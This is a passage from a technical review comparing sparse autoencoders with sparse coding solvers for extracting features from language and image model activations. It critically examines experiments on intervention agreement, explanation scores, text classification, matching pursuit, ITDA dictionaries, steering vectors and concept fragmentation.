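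The two sets of codes had similar effects, but how closely they matched depended on how the researchers equalised the strength of the interventions. On 304 new inputs to Llama, the encoder's codes switched the answer 175 times. When the researchers scaled the refitted codes to produce vectors of the same total length, 11 of those switches disappeared and one new one appeared. When they instead scaled the vectors to change the model's output distribution by the same overall amount, both sets of codes led to the same decision on every input.

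Zhang and colleagues also constructed codes meant to disagree with the encoder's. These codes used only features that the encoder had activated, reconstructed the activations at least as accurately and produced vectors of the same length at each position, but the vectors were aligned as little as possible with the encoder's. On Gemma 2 9B, the constructed codes led to a different decision from the encoder's on 77 of 478 inputs. Equalising the change in the output distribution reduced this to 8, but required information from the outputs being tested. Equally accurate codes for the same dictionary can support different conclusions about what a group of features does.

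The study does not settle which code is more faithful to the network. Zhang and colleagues use the encoder's intervention as a reference and say that agreement with it is not a measure of faithfulness. Their alternative codes can use only features that the encoder has already activated, which excludes any feature that a solver finds and the encoder misses. Equalising the strength also removes disagreements like the one on the triangle, where the encoder's vector is $0.5\,d_1$ and the solver's is $d_1$, because scaling them to the same length makes them identical. They cite one other comparison, in which Carbo and Nalisnick (2026) removed features and groups of features under different inference methods.

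A decisive version of the experiment would let the solver activate any feature in the dictionary, compare the interventions at their original strengths, and measure both codes at the same tokens. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* finds that tests of this kind often measure each dictionary's effects at positions determined by that dictionary, so they compare two dictionaries on different tokens. Two codes from one dictionary would have the same problem if each were measured only where it had an active feature. The same paper cites a result in which baselines with frozen random parts did as well as fully trained SAEs at editing a model's behaviour, with scores of 0.73 and 0.72. The experiment would need such a baseline too, because a successful edit does not by itself show that the features belong to the network.

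## Features obtained from real models

The true codes of a language model's activations are unknown, so comparisons on real models use indirect measures. O'Neill and colleagues and Barin-Pacela and colleagues each trained sparse coding and an SAE on activations from the same language model. O'Neill and colleagues tested how well another model could describe the features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well a classifier could use the codes.

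### Explaining features in GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues trained three systems on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each system learned a dictionary of 16,896 directions with the same optimiser and L1 penalty. The first was an ordinary ReLU SAE, and the second had an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units. The third was sparse coding with the locally competitive algorithm, which ran 100 inference steps on each batch.

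| | SAE | MLP encoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active features (L0) | 35.7 | 31.1 | about 18.6 |
| Dead features | 11% | 22% | none |
| Median F1 of explanations | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder had 10% less error than the SAE while using 13% fewer active features. It has about 149 million weights, compared with 13 million in the SAE encoder, but still takes far less computation than 100 solver steps.

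Sparse coding is harder to rank. Its error was 15% higher than the SAE's, but it used only about half as many features, and the experiment has no SAE of equal sparsity. Its L0 of 18.6 also depends on a cutoff, because none of the coefficients was exactly zero and O'Neill and colleagues counted only those above $10^{-5}$. The standard algorithm sets every coefficient below its threshold to exactly zero, so this implementation must have worked differently. The absence of dead features also means little, since a feature whose coefficient is never zero cannot count as dead.

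To score the explanations, O'Neill and colleagues drew 500 random features from each dictionary. For each feature, they took the ten tokens that activated it most strongly in a test set of 13.1 million, along with the output tokens that its direction most promotes or suppresses. The language model GPT-4o used these to write a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4o then read the explanation and judged which of a set of new examples activated the feature, where the set included at least five that did and five that did not.

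A median F1 of 0.6 is low for this test. If half the examples activate the feature, a judge that ignores the explanation and always answers yes scores 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Some explanations that score 0.6 may still be informative, such as one that identifies 43% of the activating examples with no false alarms. But the SAE and sparse coding tied at a level where the explanations were of limited use.

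The MLP's lead is large, but the reported Kruskal-Wallis statistic, which measures how far the three groups of scores differ in rank, is too high for the number of features. O'Neill and colleagues give it as 1,856, but with 1,500 features it cannot exceed 1,499. Either the test used more data points than the paper describes or the number is wrong.

They conclude that their results refute the assumption that features are interpretable only if the encoder is simple. The scores support this if "interpretable" means that a language model can describe when a feature is active. But the scores don't show whether the network can use the features, and Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder might find features it cannot use. An MLP with thousands of hidden units can do some of the classifying itself. One of the MLP's features fires on the word "than" in comparisons, with a perfect F1,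 and is easy to describe whether or not GPT-2 has a direction for it. The SAE had equally clear features, such as one for "first" in the phrase "first come, first served basis".

The explanations are also based on a tiny part of each feature's activity. With an L0 of 35.7, the average SAE feature would be active on about 28,000 of the test tokens, so its ten strongest activations make up less than 0.04% of the total. An encoder and a solver are also most likely to agree on strong activations. For the feature that Google DeepMind's team examined closely, the two methods differed mainly on weak activations. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend sampling examples from the whole range of activation strengths.

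They also warn that they had not optimised their sparse coding for an experiment of this size, and think poor training probably explains its low score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against sparse coding, though it is good evidence that a more flexible encoder can produce features that are easier to describe.

### Classifying text from the codes

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes from each method and on the raw activations. They used eight text datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography, the rating of an Amazon review or the topic of a news story. Their sparse coding used FISTA, with 200 iterations per activation at test time. The average accuracies over three training runs were:

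| | Sparse coding | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, where the dictionaries had 16,384 features, sparse coding did better than the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and made about 22% fewer errors on average. It also did better than the raw activations on six datasets, though by less than half a point each time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that SAE codes never do better than raw activations, but their results include one exception: on the news dataset, the SAE's accuracy was 94.62% and that of the raw activations was 94.55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

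On Pythia, sparse coding led by only 0.17 points, about as much as the accuracy on raw activations varied between runs. With 1,000 test texts per dataset, the average accuracy has a sampling error of roughly 0.3 points. The comparison between methods is more precise than that because they all classified the same texts, but establishing such a small difference would require a larger test.

The codes may also have differed in sparsity. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report no L0 for either method in these experiments, and on their artificial data the methods activated very different numbers of features. A less sparse code can give a classifier more information, so part of the difference on Gemma could come from sparsity. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, compared with 406 million in the GPT-2 experiment. Results at that scale may not carry over to SAEs trained in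 the usual way.

A more basic problem is that a classifier can succeed with the wrong features. Suppose a classifier on raw activations computes the score $w \cdot x$. If a code reconstructs $x$ accurately, a classifier that can use the whole code gets nearly the same score by giving feature $i$ the weight $w \cdot d_i$. Any dictionary with a small reconstruction error should therefore give about the same accuracy as the raw activations.

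Higher accuracy than the raw activations is more interesting, because it means the codes make some distinction easier to draw. Correct features could do this, since a boundary that is flat in the space of codes can be bent in the space of activations. Incorrect features can also do it. For example, with the four axis directions from earlier, the coefficients of $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ add up to $|x_1|$, which no linear function of $x$ can compute. A classifier might benefit from that quantity even if the network has no features along the axes.

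On artificial data, sparse coding had its clearest advantage on new combinations of features, but these tests include none. The training and test texts come from the same distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, and they leave building one to future work. One could, for example, train a sentiment classifier on favourable reviews of books and unfavourable reviews of electronics, then test it on the reverse. The Gemma result shows that sparse coding is practical with 16,384 features and gives useful codes, but not that the codes remain useful on new combinations.

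### Autoencoders that run matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* builds a short solver, matching pursuit, into the encoder of its MP-SAE, whereas full sparse coding runs a solver for a hundred or more steps. During training, gradients pass through every matching pursuit step, so the dictionary adapts to that solver.

The paper focuses mainly on hierarchies of concepts, such as "animal" with "dog" and "cat" below it. It cites evidence that directions at different levels of a hierarchy tend to be orthogonal, while directions at the same level may overlap, an arrangement it calls conditional orthogonality. Matching pursuit suits this arrangement because the residual after each selection is orthogonal to the direction just selected, so the next selection captures something that the last feature did not explain.

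An artificial test used 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were general, and three of these had three specific concepts each, which could be active only when their general concept was. When all the directions were orthogonal, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption. Their directions for specific concepts included part of the general concept, so the general concept's own coefficient was too low.

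A Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct each activation from the first part of its code as well as from the whole, avoided absorption in only some runs. In those runs, it gave concepts at the same level negative overlaps that they did not really have. MP-SAE recovered all the directions and coefficients exactly, including when directions at the same level had an overlap of 0.3. It recovered them only partially at an overlap of 0.6, and every method did badly at 0.9.

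The one-pass form of the encoders cannot be the reason for these failures, so the result is weaker evidence against such encoders than it looks. The 20 directions are linearly independent in a 20-dimensional space, so there is no superposition and the dictionary $D$ has an inverse. An encoder with $W = D^{-1}$ would return every code exactly. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs could therefore have represented the right answer, but training did not produce it.

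This may be because the methods handled sparsity differently. The other SAEs had to average 1.36 active features, the true number. MP-SAE had no such target and kept selecting features until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or its selection stopped changing. Suppose $p$ is a general direction, $c$ is a specific one orthogonal to it, and the activation is $1.6p + 1.4c$. With the true dictionary, matching pursuit reconstructs this exactly in two steps. If the dictionary has the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ in place of $c$, the first step subtracts $1.5p + 1.5c$ and the second subtracts $0.1p$. That leaves $-0.1c$, which no positive coefficient can remove.

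In this example, training for accuracy alone therefore favours the true dictionary, while an L1 penalty favours the merged one, as in the earlier "snake" example. MP-SAE may succeed as much because it lacks sparsity pressure as because its inference is better. An experiment could separate these two causes by giving the matching-pursuit encoder the same target as the other encoders.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* compared the designs on activations from four image models, using dictionaries with 25 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions. In all four models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs at the same number of active features. Across the whole dictionary, its directions overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, but the features active on the same input overlapped less.

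The larger overlaps in the dictionary are consistent with the argument that an encoder shapes the dictionary it trains with. A one-pass encoder cannot correct for interference, so training favors keeping directions apart. A solver can work with similar directions because it seldom uses them together. However, the small overlaps among active features are partly a product of the algorithm. After matching pursuit selects a direction, the residual is orthogonal to it. A second direction with an overlap of 0.95 can then have a dot product of at most 0.31 times the residual's length, so the algorithm rarely selects it next. This would happen with any dictionary, regardless of the network's features.

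MP-SAE also lets an analyst choose the number of active features after training, because each step of matching pursuit reduces the squared error or leaves it unchanged. A TopK SAE trained for one value of $k$ can reconstruct activations less accurately when allowed more active features.

The paper compares SAEs trained on CLIP and similar models, which represent images and captions in one shared space. It scores each feature by dividing its average coefficient on images by the sum of its averages on images and on captions. Most features of standard SAEs scored near 0 or 1, meaning they responded almost entirely to one kind of input, while many MP-SAE features scored near 0.5. The paper proposes that the first few selections in an MP-SAE remove what is specific to images or to text, which exposes the content that the two share.

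That is plausible, but a middling score does not show that a feature means the same thing in images and text. A feature that fired on pictures of zebras and on captions about trains would also score 0.5. A better test would be to check whether the feature responds to both an image and that image's caption.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that MP-SAE may be less suited to concepts without a hierarchy, and does not claim that it is a better design in general. For language models, Vompa's result on Qwen3-4B is evidence that matching pursuit reconstructs activations accurately, but a solver can improve reconstruction without finding truer features.

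### Dictionaries of stored activations

Matching pursuit can also use a dictionary that involves no gradient descent at all. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build one from activations that they have stored. The procedure for each new activation is short:

1. Reconstruct the activation by matching pursuit, using the current dictionary and a fixed number of steps.
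2. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, scale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.

A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error. Each direction is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it.

ITDAs are attractive because they need less training data and time than SAEs. An ITDA dictionary reached its best performance after about 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs used hundreds of millions. Leask and colleagues describe the method as 100 times faster to train. In their GPT-2 small experiments, it was 15 to 60 times faster, taking 8 minutes on average, while an SAE took between two and eight hours. This speed and the smaller data requirement let them build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card. At the time, the largest models with public SAEs had 27 billion parameters.

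On two Pythia models, replacing activations with ITDA reconstructions generally harmed the model's predictions less than using ReLU SAEs did, but more than using TopK SAEs did. On Gemma 2 2B, ITDA performed substantially worse than the SAEs. Leask and colleagues recommend ITDA where training SAEs would cost too much, but not as a replacement for good existing SAEs.

ITDA separates the solver from the learning of directions, which helps in comparing their effects. It uses an iterative solver but still performs worse than one-pass encoders with better dictionaries. This agrees with the experiments on artificial data, where the dictionary mattered more than the inference method at large sizes.

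A stored activation is also an odd choice of feature direction, because it is a sum of several features. Suppose that a network has two features, along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, that one or both are active at strength 1, and that matching pursuit is limited to one step. Reconstructing $(1, 1)$ from $(1, 0)$ alone gives a squared error of 1, so with a low threshold ITDA also stores $(1, 1)$ as a direction. Every activation can then be reconstructed exactly with one coefficient, even though one of the three stored directions is a combination of the two true features.

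The examples from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model show the same ambiguity. Leask and colleagues selected three of its 17,939 directions for illustration. One is labeled "surprising" and responds to words about surprise and amazement. Another is labeled with the token "a" but responds to offers of help, especially with homework, which was the subject of the prompt that produced the activation. An analyst cannot tell from the label alone which aspect of the stored activation matters.

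The labels are more useful for comparing models. Two networks may store the same information along different directions, but their ITDA dictionaries can still contain the same prompts and tokens. Leask and colleagues measured similarity as the number of shared labels divided by the number of distinct labels across the two dictionaries. On separately trained copies of GPT-2 small, this measure matched each layer to its counterpart with 88% accuracy, compared with 69% for centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure.

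K-SVD, a classical dictionary learning method that Michal Aharon and coworkers introduced in 2006, can refine such directions. It alternates between finding codes with a greedy solver and updating the dictionary one direction at a time. It updates $d_i$ by taking the activations in which feature $i$ is active, subtracting the contributions of all the other features, and finding the one direction, with a coefficient for each activation, that best fits what remains. This direction is the leading singular vector of those residuals, which is why the method is named after the singular value decomposition (SVD).

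K-SVD updates each direction and its coefficients together, whereas the gradient step described earlier changes only the direction. In principle, K-SVD could start from stored activations and turn combinations of features into purer features. It would still need to compute codes for all the training activations in every round, and like other dictionary learning methods, it can settle on a poor solution.

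### Decomposing steering vectors

Solvers can also decompose vectors that no encoder was trained on, such as steering vectors, which experimenters add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to make one is to take the average activation on one set of inputs, such as angry texts, and subtract the average on another, such as calm ones. Writing a steering vector as a sum of feature directions could reveal what else it changes.

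A trained encoder is poorly suited to decomposing the difference between the averages of two sets of activations. It subtracts the shared offset $b_d$ from its input, but that offset has already canceled out in the difference. Its thresholds are also tuned to the feature strengths that occur in ordinary activations. Even without these problems, a ReLU encoder cannot return the negative coefficients needed to represent features that are stronger in the second set.

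Suppose that the first set of inputs activates $d_1$ of the triangle and the second activates $d_2$. The steering vector is

$$v = d_1 - d_2 = (1.5,\, -0.87).$$

The encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top v)$ returns $(1.5, 0, 0)$, which overstates the first feature and misses that $v$ suppresses the second. A solver restricted to non-negative coefficients finds an exact code, $(2, 0, 1)$, but it includes a third feature that neither set of inputs contains. With negative coefficients allowed, an L1 solver returns $(1, -1, 0)$, apart from shrinkage, because this code has an L1 norm of 2, compared with 3 for $(2, 0, 1)$.

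Gradient pursuit can allow negative coefficients if it skips the step that removes them and selects features by the absolute size of their dot products. This version is less reliable than the L1 solver on this example. If it selects $d_1$ first, with coefficient 1.5, the residual is $(0, -0.87)$. The residual's dot products with $d_2$ and $d_3$ are then $-0.75$ and $0.75$, which are equal in absolute size, so the selection rule cannot distinguish the right feature from the wrong one. An analyst who decomposes a steering vector should therefore check whether different solvers find the same features, and whether adding each feature to the model separately has the expected effect.

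### Baselines and repeated runs

Equal scores for an encoder and a solver are informative only if the test can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. The random baselines of February 2026 cast doubt on whether some tests can, because SAEs with frozen random parts edited a model's behaviour as well as fully trained ones. If making part of an SAE random doesn't lower its score on a test, the test may well also fail to detect a difference between two inference methods.

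The comparisons on GPT-2 and Gemma lack a random dictionary as a baseline. O'Neill and colleagues compare three trained systems with each other, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare their codes with raw activations. Adding a random dictionary of the same size, with the same encoder or solver, would show how much of each score depends on learned directions.

Loss recovered passed this check in Google DeepMind's experiment, where gradient pursuit did very poorly with a random dictionary. But a random dictionary is much easier to rule out with a reconstruction measure than a dictionary of false directions that fit well, such as the rotated triangle.

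Repeating the training is another way to check features without knowing the true ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues list as a known limitation of SAEs. If two runs give different dictionaries, at least one is missing some of the network's features. Training both sparse coding and SAEs several times on the same activations would show which is more consistent. Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are right, because every run could merge the same general and specific concepts.

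### Concepts with more than one dimension

All these comparisons assume that the network's concepts are single directions with sparse coefficients. If this assumption is wrong, neither a better encoder nor a better solver will find the concepts. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* describes such a failure in its title. It concerns SAEs, but sparse coding with an L1 penalty makes a similar independence assumption.

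Minimising the squared error plus $\lambda\|a\|_1$ gives the most probable code if the noise is Gaussian and each coefficient is drawn independently from a distribution that favours small values. The penalty is a sum over individual features, with no term for which of them belong together. A concept that varies in several dimensions violates the independence assumption. For example, the angle from which a picture shows an object might correspond to a point on a circle, whose two coordinates are closely related because each determines the size of the other.

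A circle of radius 1 shows how the L1 penalty leads to fragments. Four directions at right angles can already represent every point on it exactly with non-negative coefficients, and so can any larger set of evenly spaced directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between neighbouring directions, the average L1 norm over the circle is

$$\frac{\tan(\theta/2)}{\theta/2} .$$

The average penalty is 1.27 for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen. Adding directions lowers the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so a dictionary with spare capacity will keep dividing the circle into more features. TopK also favors more directions, because with $k = 1$ the average squared error falls from 0.18 for four directions to 0.05 for eight and 0.01 for sixteen.

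Each fragment would look like a reasonable feature, because it would fire on objects seen from a particular range of angles and an automated explanation could describe it accurately. An analyst who studied the fragments separately would miss that they form one continuous variable. Using a solver would make the coefficients more accurate but leave the fragments the same.

Leask and colleagues mention group sparsity, an extension of the classical methods that changes this incentive. It groups directions and penalises the length of each group's coefficient vector instead of the sum of the coefficients. With two orthogonal directions in one group and coefficients of either sign, the penalty is exactly 1 everywhere on the circle, and adding directions cannot lower it without reducing accuracy. The analyst has to decide in advance how many dimensions each concept may have, or find a way to learn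 the groups from the activations.
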